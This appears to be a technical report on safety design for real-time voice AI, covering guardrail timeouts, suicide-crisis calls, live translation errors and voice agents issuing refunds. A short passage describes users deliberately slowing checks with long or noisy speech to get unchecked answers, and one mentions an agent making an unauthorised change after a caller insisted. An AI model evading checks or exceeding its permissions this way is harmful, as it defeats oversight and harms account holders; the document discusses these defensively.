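The check may also rely on an unreliable transcript. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate turns, so a server divides the overlapping speech into messages. The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and speaker can change as more speech arrives. A check that reads the provisional version could attribute the assistant's words to the user, but one that waits for the final version may run too late to interrupt. Uberti and Malkani don't say which version the safety checks use.

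### A call about suicide

Suppose someone spends ten minutes telling a voice assistant about losing a job, then says, "My family would be better off without me." *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes feeling like a burden as an implicit sign of suicidal thinking (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). But the speaker might only mean that they should move away to find work.

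If the alarm is false, a recorded helpline message will be jarring, though it does little damage if the conversation then continues. It is probably better to steer the model by instructing it to ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, as crisis-prevention courses teach ordinary people to do. The question makes sense whether or not the alarm is right, and the answer provides much better evidence for the next check.

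A late stop is harder to repair. Suppose the model agrees, as a show of sympathy, that the family would manage. If the system cuts the voice off after that sentence, the person hears agreement and then silence. The system's next words have to say that the statement was wrong and ask whether the person is safe.

If the system ends the call, it can't do any of this. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be a harm, and that a crisis number alone is not a safety plan. A safety plan is written with the person and covers warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the damage "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" and suggest that it could include shame, a sense of abandonment and less willingness to seek help later. They say this is a concept, not a finding. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) draws on a survey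 of 53 people and interviews with 16, all of them either people who use language models for mental health support or professionals in the field. They experienced a refusal as a series of stages, including how the model worded it, where it referred them and what happened afterwards. None of this work measures what happens to people after an AI system hangs up on them.

A crisis conversation may achieve little before it ends, as a case from a human crisis line shows. According to VA OIG (2024), testimony from the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, a veteran texted the US Veterans Crisis Line at 10:14 p.m. in early 2021 and described a plan for suicide. Fox News reports that the veteran's last text came at 11:02, that the responder kept trying and ended the exchange at 11:29, and that the veteran died at 11:40. VA OIG found that the responder's assessment was inadequate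 and that the responder did not make an effective safety plan, involve a family member in safety planning or consider moving the conversation to a telephone call.

One case can't show that ending the exchange made a difference, and the main failures came earlier. But a voice product will face the same situation. If someone discloses a plan and then goes quiet, a system that treats silence as the end of the call will hang up, perhaps at the worst moment.

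The evidence is better for keeping people in contact with a trained person. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. Another review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, cautions that most of the support comes from uncontrolled studies, so some callers might have felt better without the call. The benefit of talking to a counsellor also may not extend to talking to a model.

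### How well models handle a crisis

Much of the difficulty in redirecting a user may come after the safety message. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted text conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user began each conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help, 99.7% of the time in the first reply.

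After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. When the user declined help and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety but did not repeat the referral. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer model persisted less.

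Nepal and colleagues point out that more persistence isn't obviously better. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but almost never asked about safety after the user changed the subject. The clearest gap is that only 173 (2%) of 8,818 replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. Someone might be afraid of the police or of being kept in hospital against their will, and repeating the same phone number won't address that fear.

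*DistressBench* (2026) reports a related problem in 25 models tested on 718 text conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one required step, such as naming the right crisis service, 35.3% of the time. A guardrail that detects crises perfectly but leaves the response to the model would therefore still go wrong fairly often, which is a good reason to use prepared messages for the essential steps.

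Spoken replies may leave out even more. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same account of a fight that ended in an injury, 30 times by text and 30 times by voice, and counted the replies that clearly told the user to get medical care.

| Assistant | Text replies urging care | Voice replies urging care | Median words, text | Median words, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
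| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

Shorter replies explain only part of the drop, because GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones. Voice wasn't worse in every respect, since GPT asked about the user's safety in 15 of its spoken replies and only 4 of its written ones. The test used a single story about an injury, so it may not predict how the same assistants respond to suicidal thoughts.

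The sound of the reply could matter too. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, played 38 seven-turn scripts to gpt-realtime, an OpenAI voice model. In the last turn, the user asked the model to be their therapist or to check in on them every day. The replies to this request were on average 4.5 seconds shorter than those in the first three turns. The voice was also faster, lower and quieter, which a transcript would not show.

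Kim and colleagues interpret these changes as a loss of warmth. However, the first three turns were mostly requests for information, which tend to get longer answers, and a low, quiet voice can be soothing. The two people who listened to a sample of the recordings did hear warmth at particular moments, including when the model accepted the request. It accepted 58% of the time in speech and 63% in text, a difference too small to be meaningful with 38 scripts.

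GPT-Live scored well on self-harm in OpenAI's own tests, but those tests scored the model's replies, not the interruptions. During a very long call, when GPT-Live's memory is more than 90% full, the system starts a replacement with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, some of it summarized. A caller's remark about being a burden could be lost, so the application should store any warning signs separately.

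### When the check itself fails

A system *fails open* if it releases output when a check breaks down or runs out of time, and *fails closed* if it withholds it. The choice matters more often than one might expect. If 1 check in 100 misses its deadline and the misses are independent, the chance that an answer with 20 checks meets at least one miss is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

18% of such answers will depend on what the system does after a timeout. Misses tend to cluster, because a server that is slow for one sentence is usually slow for the next. If every miss fell in the same answers, only 1% of answers would be affected, but those would have no working checks.

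Suppose a service gives a million of these answers, 100 of them harmful, and its guardrail catches 95 of the 100 when every check finishes. With independent misses, the two simple rules compare with a compromise as follows:

| Rule | Harmless answers interrupted by timeouts | Harmful answers caught late or not at all because of a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | None | About 1 |
| Fail closed after two misses in a row | About 1,900 | About 1 |
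| Fail closed after any miss | About 182,000 | None |

Failing closed on every missed check would interrupt 182,000 harmless answers to stop a single harmful one. A missed check is not evidence of harm, so the probability of harm stays at 1 in 10,000. The stopping threshold therefore justifies stopping only if a harmful answer is about 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, which could be true of help with a biological weapon but not of swearing.

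In the last column, the compromise looks no better than failing open, but it limits the damage in a long outage. If each check rereads the answer from the start, the next check can still catch a problem after one miss, so detection is delayed by a sentence. Under a pure fail-open rule, an outage would let the whole answer through.

A sensible time limit prevents many misses. When a system writes text well ahead of its speech, a guardrail can often wait two seconds and try again. If the second attempt also fails 1 time in 100, independently of the first, about 0.2% of the answers with 20 checks will have an unresolved miss. Waiting to retry doesn't work at the start of an answer or with a model like Moshi.

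OpenAI's advice to developers uses both rules. An action that needs approval stays blocked if its check fails or times out. An application that checks speech before playing it should discard a piece and use a safe fallback if the check times out or the transcript is missing. But for most applications, OpenAI recommends monitoring the transcript while the conversation continues. In practice, that arrangement fails open, because a check that never finishes doesn't stop the voice.

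OpenAI's own audio path may work the same way. Uberti and Malkani write that a slow back-end service can delay its own result but can't stall the sound, which is good for conversation. They don't specify whether the safety checks run in such a service, but if they do, the voice will also keep going while a check is stuck.

Discarded speech stays in the model's record of the conversation. If the system withholds a sentence containing a helpline number because the check timed out, the model may later act as though it has already given the number. The application therefore has to tell the model what the user didn't hear.

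### Falling back to a more limited service

Failing closed needn't mean silence. With graceful degradation, a wrongful stop costs the user less, so a developer can withhold unchecked output more readily.

In the mildest version, if the check hasn't finished after a second, the system says something like "let me check that" and waits a little longer. It can give shorter answers while checks are slow, since these need fewer checks. An answer with three checks has a 3% chance of at least one miss, compared with 18% for one with twenty. The system can also use a short scripted reply, whose wording needs no check.

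Another option is to inspect the whole answer before delivering any of it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this as an early step against a user who may be breaking the company's rules. OpenAI delays the stream while it runs extra checks, and the user sees either the answer or nothing. Other users still get the fast service. Full inspection works best with short spoken replies, which it delays very little.

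Switching from voice to text gives the system more time to check its output, because people tolerate a longer wait when reading. This works for someone with a phone in their hand, but not for a driver, a blind user without a screen reader, or someone calling on a landline.

The most complete fallback is a transfer to a person. Businesses already do this, and OpenAI sells a product, Presence, whose agents can escalate to people. Such transfers are much less developed for people in crisis. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support rather than giving them a number to call. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature comes somewhat closer. According to OpenAI, it can tell a person the user has chosen that self-harm came up and encourage them to check in, without sharing the conversation.

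Clinicians distinguish a referral from a *warm handoff*, in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Participants at the Partnership on AI's workshop in March called warm handoffs by AI largely unsolved. A telephone agent seems like a good place to start, because it could ask permission, place the call and stay on the line until a counsellor answers. It needs to ask because some people avoid helplines for fear that the counsellor will send the police.

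Capacity may be the bigger obstacle. Ni and Yang quote an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the 150 million people who use its voice and dictation features would include 225,000 such users a week. According to Task & Purpose, the Veterans Crisis Line received close to 4 million calls between 2021 and 2024, which is roughly 20,000 a week. The same article covers a US Government Accountability Office review that found veterans abandoned text conversations more often when responders handled two at once.

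Many users would decline a transfer, so 225,000 overestimates the number of calls. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1 user in 100 each week would add 1.5 million people. A company that wants to transfer many users will have to pay for counsellors, and it should ask a flagged user a question or two before starting a transfer.

### How these measures can backfire

Users may learn to distrust interruptions. If harm is rare, nearly all stops will be mistakes, and someone whose assistant has cut off three harmless answers will probably ignore the next warning. Developers can reduce this problem by requiring stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. A weak signal might lead only to steering, which a user may not notice, while a recorded message or an ended call should require a much higher probability of harm. The drawback is that silent steering changes an answer without telling the user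 why. OpenAI tells developers to test for false positives but gives no results for its own interruptions.

People can also trigger degraded modes on purpose. Someone who learns that long or noisy speech slows down the check could use it to get unchecked answers from a system that fails open. The calculation in favour of failing open relied on harmful answers being no more common during timeouts than at other times, which is no longer true when an attacker causes the timeouts. Repeated timeouts from one user should therefore be treated as a warning sign and trigger full inspection. A fallback also mustn't be easier to misuse than the normal service, so it should offer shorter answers and fewer tools without loosening the rules.

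The opposite trick is to use the safeguards against someone else, for example by shouting something alarming near their phone so that the system ends the call. A permanent penalty would make this worse. OpenAI can block an individual user of a developer's product after a high-confidence violation, and says it can't currently undo such a block. At present it may restrict or block users for suspicious biological or chemical activity, where a harsh rule is easier to defend. On a general voice service, an abusive caller may also be in danger. The Veterans Crisis Line deals with people who threaten its staff or make sexual remarks, and the Government Accountability Office criticised it for passing these people to untrained responders.

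The most serious objection to failing closed is that it hurts people who need help. Suppose someone says that they want to die, the model writes a kind and sensible reply, and the check times out. If the system withholds the reply, the person hears nothing. Failing open, by delivering the reply unchecked, would usually be better because most such replies are safe, but the model might say something terrible.

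A developer can avoid choosing between the two here by having the system play a recording that a clinician approved months earlier. The recording might say that the assistant is still there, ask whether the person is in immediate danger and offer to connect them to a counsellor. It should be stored on the user's device, along with the code that plays it, so that both still work if the server fails.

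## Live translation

A live translator can't fall back on a recorded message, because the speaker decides what it has to say. It also has to start before the speaker has finished the sentence. An assistant has usually heard the whole question before it answers, but a translator working from German may have to choose an English verb before it hears the German one.

The main danger is that the translation changes the speaker's meaning. "We gave the medicine yesterday" is an ordinary sentence that would pass any guardrail that checks only the translation, but it could do a lot of harm if the doctor actually said they had stopped the medicine. To catch this error, a check has to compare the translation with the original speech, which is still coming in.

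### Starting before the verb

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, proposed a very simple rule for when to start, which they named *wait-k*. The system listens to $k$ words and then produces one translated word for each further word it hears. When it chooses translated word number $t$, it has heard

$$g(t)=\min(k+t-1,\;|x|)$$

words of the original, where $|x|$ is the length of the sentence. Once the speaker has finished, the system produces the rest of the translation immediately.

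German often puts the verb at the end. "Wir haben das Medikament gestern abgesetzt" means "We stopped the medicine yesterday", but the German order is "We have the medicine yesterday stopped". The table shows what could happen with a short wait and a longer one.

| English word | Latest German word heard, $k=3$ | Output | Latest German word heard, $k=5$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | das | We | gestern | We |
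| 2 | Medikament | gave (a guess) | abgesetzt | stopped |
| 3 | gestern | the | abgesetzt | the |
| 4 | abgesetzt | medicine | abgesetzt | medicine |
| 5 | abgesetzt | yesterday | abgesetzt | yesterday |

With $k=3$, the system has to commit to a verb two words before it hears one. To measure the cost of waiting longer, Ma and colleagues defined *average lagging*, the number of source words by which a translation trails the speaker:

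$$AL=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\left(g(t)-\frac{t-1}{r}\right)$$

The ratio $r$ is the length of the translation divided by the length of the original, here 5/6, and $\tau$ is the position of the first translated word for which the system has heard the whole sentence. The fraction $(t-1)/r$ is how much of the original a translator with no lag would have needed before producing word $t$.

With $k=3$, $\tau$ is 4 and the average is $(3+2.8+2.6+2.4)/4=2.7$ words. With $k=5$, $\tau$ is 2 and the average is $(5+4.8)/2=4.9$ words. At 150 words a minute, the longer wait adds less than a second here, but in a long German sentence the verb may be ten or more words away.

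Ma and colleagues trained their models on unfinished sentences, so they learned to predict what came next. This sometimes works very well. Given a Chinese sentence in the order "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet", a wait-2 model produced "met" three words before the speaker reached the verb.

Guesses from German were much less reliable. In a human evaluation of 100 sentences, the wait-3 model guessed at least one word in 44% of them, and 26% of the guessed words were right. The wait-5 model guessed in 27% of the sentences and got 56% of the guessed words right. For the wait-7 model, the figures were 8% and 60%, though the 60% is probably based on only a dozen or so words.

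A wrong guess can also read fluently. One Chinese news sentence described the American authorities as concerned about a missing Saudi reporter, and the wait-3 model translated it correctly before receiving the word for "concerned". When the researchers changed that word to "dissatisfied", the model still produced "very concerned". A wait-5 model got it right. In another example, an English speaker described a fire as the largest in the health system "since the founding of new China", but the Chinese translation read "in recent years". The phrase has to come early in the Chinese sentence, but the speaker said it last, so only a very long wait would have prevented the error.

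### Deciding when enough has been heard

A fixed $k$ is too long for easy sentences and too short for hard ones, so most later systems adjust the wait as they translate. One method is *local agreement*, in which the system translates again each time more speech arrives and releases only the opening words that successive versions share. Suppose the version after "Medikament" is "We have the medicine" and the version after "gestern" is "We gave the medicine yesterday". The system releases only "We". But if both versions wrongly contain "gave", the system releases the mistake.

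AlignAtt, another adaptive rule, uses the model's attention to estimate roughly which part of the audio the model is using for the next word. If that part is the most recent audio, the system waits, because the speaker may not have finished the phrase. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Sharipov Ortega and Macháček, 2026) compares AlignAtt with a simple method that repeatedly translates a sliding window of recent speech. From English to German, AlignAtt scored over 8 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation.

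The model can also learn to wait. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents Hikari, which chooses every 80 milliseconds between a piece of text and a special "wait" token. One example sentence begins "I met the man" and then describes his red hat and blue suitcase. Japanese puts "met" at the end, so Hikari pauses for nearly two seconds and then produces several words in a burst.

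To train Hikari, Koshkin and colleagues matched the words of each translation to words in the original, and placed each matched word after the speaker had finished its counterpart. The training data therefore contains no examples of translating a verb before hearing it, whereas wait-k training rewards doing so. This difference matters for safety, but it isn't clear whether it prevents invented verbs in practice, because the researchers reported only automatic scores.

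A model can also learn to wait too long. The first version of Hikari tended to fall silent and then have trouble catching up. Further training on examples with artificial delays cut its lag when translating into German by 1.5 seconds and raised its BLEU score by 11 points.

### Correcting captions and correcting speech

On a screen, a system can show its best guess immediately and change it later. With *retranslation*, it translates everything heard so far each time more speech arrives, and replaces the caption:

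| Latest word heard | Caption |
|---|---|
| Medikament | We have the medicine |
| gestern | We gave the medicine yesterday |
| abgesetzt | We stopped the medicine yesterday |

A corrected caption replaces a wrong one within a second, so readers have little time to act on the mistake. However, captions that keep changing, an effect called flicker, are hard to read. Developers can reduce flicker by hiding the last few words of each version until they stop changing, which delays those words slightly.

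Some caption systems cannot revise their text. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate returns speech and text together. The sample code in OpenAI's *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* (2026) only adds words to the caption, so a wrong verb stays on the screen.

A speech translator, like any voice product, has to make its corrections aloud. "Sorry, we stopped the medicine" takes two seconds to say, during which the doctor says another five words that need translating. The listener may also not know whether the translator or the doctor is apologising. GPT-Realtime-Translate imitates the speaker's tone and pitch, so a correction could sound as though the doctor had changed their mind about the treatment. A distinct voice for corrections would solve this, but developers can't currently choose the model's voice.

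### How far behind current systems run

Google's engineers chose a fixed delay for the speech translation they launched in Google Meet and on Pixel 10 phones. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) reports that the delay is normally two seconds plus computing time, compared with four to five seconds for older cascaded systems. A longer delay improved the translation but made conversation harder. The engineers planned to let the delay vary for languages whose word order differs greatly from that of English.

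Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, released in June 2026, outputs translated speech continuously and stays "just a few seconds behind the speaker", according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*.

Koshkin and colleagues compared Hikari with this model and GPT-Realtime-Translate on translating English speech into three languages. The table gives their results for 21 conference talks. COMET is a quality score from a model trained to imitate human ratings. Lag is the average delay of the translated text, including computing time.

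| System | Into German | Into Japanese | Into Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 0.90, 3.9 s | 0.76, 4.5 s | 0.81, 4.4 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 0.88, 2.0 s | 0.70, 2.0 s | 0.78, 2.8 s |
| Hikari | 0.80, 1.8 s | 0.66, 3.1 s | 0.69, 1.9 s |

Across five test sets and three languages, OpenAI's model had a higher COMET score than Google's in 14 of 15 comparisons and a longer lag in 14 of 15. Judged by COMET, OpenAI seems to have traded speed for accuracy, but Google's model had the higher BLEU score in 13 comparisons. OpenAI considers BLEU a weak guide to the quality of speech translation because a good translation may use different words from the reference.

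OpenAI's model was slowest on a set of YouTube videos translated into Japanese, with an average lag of 8.7 seconds. Even a four-second lag is awkward in conversation. If it applies in both directions, someone who asks a question waits about eight seconds for the answer, plus the time the other person takes to think.

Apple's Live Translation runs on the user's iPhone and plays the translation through AirPods. Cult of Mac describes an awkward pause after the other person stops talking, which happens because the system waits for the end of a phrase in case the meaning changes. This slows the conversation but avoids most of the guessing. Which?'s *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature* found the translations generally accurate, with a few words lost and some grammatical slips.

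The original voice may be the listener's best clue that a translation is wrong. They may notice an angry tone behind a friendly sentence, or recognise a name or number that was mistranslated. OpenAI recommends turning the original down instead of muting it when speakers are likely to mix languages, because the model may stay silent during speech that is already in the listener's language. Its video-call demo plays the original at 15% volume during the translation. AirPods use noise cancellation to lower the other person's voice. This probably makes the translation easier to follow, as Apple (2025) claims, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice.

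### Falling further behind

Average delays measured on short recordings can be misleading. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) first tests speech-to-speech systems on recordings of about 45 seconds. From German to English, the commercial system Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 scored 88.6 out of 100 for quality with a lag of 5.9 seconds. Two research models, Hibiki-Zero and Meta's SeamlessStreaming, scored about 79 with lags of 3.3 and 3.8 seconds.

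In tests on ten-minute talks in English, Seed LiveInterpret and SeamlessStreaming both fell further and further behind, except when Seed LiveInterpret translated into Chinese. By the end of a talk, translation into Japanese lagged by more than 200 seconds, so a listener could be hearing about a slide that the speaker had left three minutes earlier.

The lag grew mostly because a Japanese translation typically took up to three seconds longer to say than the English sentence. At an extra 1.5 seconds per sentence, the voice would be three minutes behind after 120 sentences. Chinese translations were shorter than the originals, which let the system catch up. The published average lag for Seed LiveInterpret into Japanese, 9.4 seconds, omits much of this delay because it excludes everything the system says after the speaker has finished.

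Ma and colleagues had the same problem with text, because Chinese sentences become about 25% longer in English. They solved it by producing five English words for every four Chinese ones. A system that speaks its translation would have to talk faster or leave things out.

One advantage of a long queue is that the system can correct a wrong verb it has written but not yet spoken, without the listener noticing. But checking the text wouldn't have caught another of Seed LiveInterpret's faults. Xue and colleagues transcribed its Japanese speech with two speech recognisers, and each got about 27% of the characters wrong compared with the system's own text, which suggests that the voice was garbled.

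### Offensive words that the speaker didn't say

Translation software sometimes adds an insult or obscenity that isn't in the original, an error researchers call *added toxicity*. It may come from a misheard word, or from training examples in which the translation was ruder than the original. The listener has no reason to blame the software, particularly if it imitates the speaker's voice.

Meta's Seamless project, which produced SeamlessStreaming in 2023, measured added toxicity by using lists of offensive terms in many languages to find translations that contained such a term when the original did not. To reduce added toxicity, its researchers removed training examples in which the original or the translation was more offensive than the other. If the model added an offensive word to a translation, they had it translate the sentence again with that word banned.

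Comparing a translation with the original to find added swear words, and translating again with those words banned, are both harder in live speech. If a German sentence ends with a swear word and the system correctly predicts it before the speaker says it, the English swear word will at first look like an addition because nothing in the original matches it yet. And the system can't translate again with the word banned once the listener has heard it. Holding the output back briefly would allow time for both steps but lengthen the lag.

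Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* warns that translations may be "inaccurate, unexpected or offensive", but doesn't estimate how often. The test list in OpenAI's *Realtime translation* covers names, numbers, accents and overlapping speech, but not insults that the speaker never made. Developers should test for these too, since a basic test only needs recordings of polite conversation and a list of offensive words.

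### Translating a real threat

Suppose a landlord tells a tenant, through a translation app, "If you're still here on Friday, I'll break your legs." If a guardrail blocks the sentence, the tenant misses the warning, and if the model softens it to "I'll be very upset", the tenant may not realize that staying is dangerous.

An ordinary output guardrail reads only the translation, so it can't tell a real threat from one that the model added:

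| The speaker's words | The translation | Ordinary output guardrail | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | The same threat | Blocks it | Deliver it |
| Harmless | A threat | Blocks it | Block or correct it |
| A threat | Harmless | Passes it | Correct it |
| Harmless | Harmless, but with a different meaning | Passes it | Correct it |

The guardrail acts correctly in only one of the four cases. A translation guardrail should compare the meaning of the original sentence with that of its translation. This takes longer than searching one of them for dangerous content, and it may not be possible until the original sentence is finished.

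OpenAI runs classifiers on sessions in the service that offers GPT-Realtime-Translate, and the classifiers can halt a conversation that violates its rules on harmful content, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). The announcement doesn't explain how the classifiers treat a threat that the model has translated faithfully. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) refers readers to the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying general model, for Live Translate's safety policies. Rules written for an assistant's own answers may not suit translations of what someone else said.

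OpenAI built a separate translation model partly because general voice models sometimes answer a question or follow an instruction when they should translate it. OpenAI says GPT-Live, the full-duplex model in ChatGPT Voice, can also translate live. Because GPT-Live has the safety training of an assistant, it might refuse to translate a landlord's threat to a tenant, or start comforting the tenant.

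There is a reasonable case for some filtering. A person could use a translator to harass strangers in a language they don't speak, or to get weapons instructions from a foreign-language video. A broadcaster may not want slurs from a live speech to reach thousands of listeners. But the broadcaster can decide whether to filter them for its own audience, while someone in a private conversation usually needs to know what the other person said. The case for blocking weapons instructions is much stronger, because the translation itself gives the listener a dangerous ability.

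If a system withholds something, it should tell the listener, for example with "The speaker made a threat, which this service has not translated." Otherwise, a tenant who heard nothing might assume there was nothing to translate.

The listener also has to know who made the threat. Google DeepMind warns that Live Translate can get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. An accurately translated threat could then seem to come from the wrong person.

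### Clinics, courts and human interpreters

Mistakes matter most in medical, legal and emergency conversations, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide little evidence about how often they happen there. OpenAI warns that GPT-Realtime-Translate can substitute wrong names, and tells developers to test legal and medical terms themselves. Developers can't give the model a glossary to correct terms it gets wrong. Neither OpenAI's guides nor Google DeepMind's documentation for Live Translate gives an error rate for medical consultations or court hearings.

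General quality scores can miss a serious error, because a translation that turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty" still gets nearly every word right. Suppose, for illustration, that a consultation contains 30 facts that must be correct and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 26%, though real errors would cluster around difficult accents and bad microphones. A hospital would need bilingual reviewers to compare the recordings and count errors in names, doses and negations separately.

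It is often better to wait for the complete sentence before translating details such as a dose or an address. Translating after the speaker has finished roughly doubles the length of a conversation, while simultaneous translation adds only a few seconds. A doctor could reasonably use simultaneous translation to ask about symptoms, but wait for full sentences when explaining a dose and then ask the patient to repeat it back. A caller reporting a fire has less time, but the address is still worth repeating.

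Human interpreters make mistakes too. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that interpreters routinely leave things out because they can't remember everything, and that their error rates rise steeply after just minutes. They can interpret for only about 15 to 30 minutes at a time. They also start a few seconds late and sometimes guess how a sentence will end. OpenAI trained GPT-Realtime-Translate on thousands of hours of professional interpreting, which taught it to wait for context. It may also have learned to leave some things out, as interpreters do.

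Software doesn't get tired as human interpreters do, but the systems that Xue and colleagues tested got worse in other ways over ten minutes. The bigger difference is that an interpreter who misses the name of a drug can ask the doctor to repeat it. OpenAI's translation sessions have no turns in which the model could ask, so it has to guess the name or leave it out.

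## Live assistants that look things up and act

Unlike a live translator, an assistant can tell the user that it is checking something and then check it. It can also act, for example by refunding an order or moving a hospital appointment, and the effects of a mistaken action can last long after the call. Developers increasingly delegate this work to a slower model, which searches, reasons or uses tools (programs that look up or change records) while a fast model keeps talking.

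### Two models at different speeds

*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA in which a fast speech model delegates requests to a text model. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the fast model produces a special token that marks the request for delegation. It says something like "Let me pull that up", and the system sends a transcript of the request to the text model, which calls whatever tools it needs and writes an answer. The fast model stays silent until the system inserts that answer into its text. It is trained to repeat the inserted answer word for word.

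In customer-service tests, the filler began 0.7 to 0.8 seconds after the user stopped talking, and the median wait for a real answer was about three seconds. If a second large model took 0.7 seconds to check the finished answer before the voice repeated it, the wait would grow to about 3.7 seconds, and the user would already have heard the filler.

Delegation partly reconciles speed with safety because small talk streams at once, while facts and actions wait for a fuller check. Delegation also makes the answers much better. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 answered 75.2% of questions correctly with help from the slower model it delegates to, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

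In *SALMONN-duo*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fast model to delegate to a slower one only the questions it couldn't handle alone. They had the fast model's underlying language model answer each training question three times, and used the correctness of those answers to decide whether the fast model should learn to delegate that question. After training, the fast model delegated 16% of an easy set of questions and 61% of a hard one.

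A system can start a lookup early and discard the result if the user changes their mind, but an action such as a refund needs more care. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live-1 to Codex, its coding agent, applies the same distinction by letting Codex read files without asking for approval but not change them.

### A refund by telephone

Suppose a caller wants their money back for a pair of headphones. The table shows one reasonable way to handle the call.

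| Moment | What the voice can say | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The caller asks for a refund | "I'll look up the order." | Nothing |
| The system finds the order | "I can see the headphones, delivered on Monday." | The caller has proved who they are |
| The refund is ready to send | "Shall I refund £40 to the card ending 4412?" | The shop's software has confirmed that the order qualifies |
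| The caller agrees | "I'm sending the refund now." | The caller has finished speaking, and the system has sent the request |
| The payment service responds | "The refund has gone through." | The order record shows the refund |

The wording matters from the first row. "I'll refund that for you" is as quick to say as "I'll look up the order", but it promises something the system hasn't checked.

Xu and colleagues call the point where a system starts to rely on its interpretation of speech the *commitment boundary*. The system can revise its interpretation freely until then, but afterwards other software may already be acting on it. The boundary may come after the user's turn ends.

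The system shouldn't ask for confirmation at every step, because callers would soon say yes without listening. Let $p$ be the probability that a detail is wrong, $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the cost of acting on it and $C_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of asking. If the caller would notice the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{\text{wrong}}>C_{\text{ask}}$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a detail is wrong, and asking the caller to confirm takes five seconds. If a wrong refund takes ten minutes to sort out, acting without asking wastes 30 seconds on average, so the system should ask. If looking up the wrong order wastes only ten seconds, the average loss is half a second, so the system should go ahead without asking. The question has to state the amount and the card, because a caller who hears only "Shall I go ahead?" can't catch a misheard number.

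A yes also doesn't prove that the caller is allowed to have the refund. Negi and colleagues mention a test in which a voice agent made an unauthorised change after a caller kept insisting. The payment software itself should therefore reject any forbidden refund the model submits. Recognising the caller's voice isn't enough either, because a correctly identified caller on a shared account may still lack permission.

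Once the caller agrees, the system can delay the action while the voice keeps talking. The voice might say, "All right, forty pounds to the card ending 4412", and the software could then wait two seconds before sending the request. This gives the caller a last chance to say "no, the other card" without an awkward silence.

Acting faster may also mean more errors. Xu and colleagues cite a full-duplex model that made correct tool calls 85.6% of the time with a delay of 0.65 seconds, while a cascaded system was correct 91.3% of the time with a delay of 2.77 seconds. The systems differ in other ways, so the extra time may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, but waiting two more seconds is worthwhile if it prevents a wrong payment.

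### Cancelling and undoing

If a caller shouts "stop" while a live assistant is sending a payment, the assistant may stop speaking and the payment may still go through. Negi and colleagues point out that stopping speech doesn't necessarily stop a pending action. The system needs a separate command to cancel the action, and must then check whether the cancellation arrived in time.

To reverse a completed refund, the shop would have to charge the card again, which is a new action that needs the caller's permission and may fail. Xu and colleagues call this kind of repair *compensation*. A system should know before it acts whether compensation is possible, and ask for permission more carefully when it isn't.

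When an assistant moves an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, booking Thursday before cancelling Tuesday can make a failure easier to repair. If the cancellation then fails, the patient has two appointments, which is annoying for the clinic but easy to fix. If the assistant cancels first and the booking fails, the patient may have no appointment at all. The assistant should wait until both steps have succeeded before saying that the appointment has moved.

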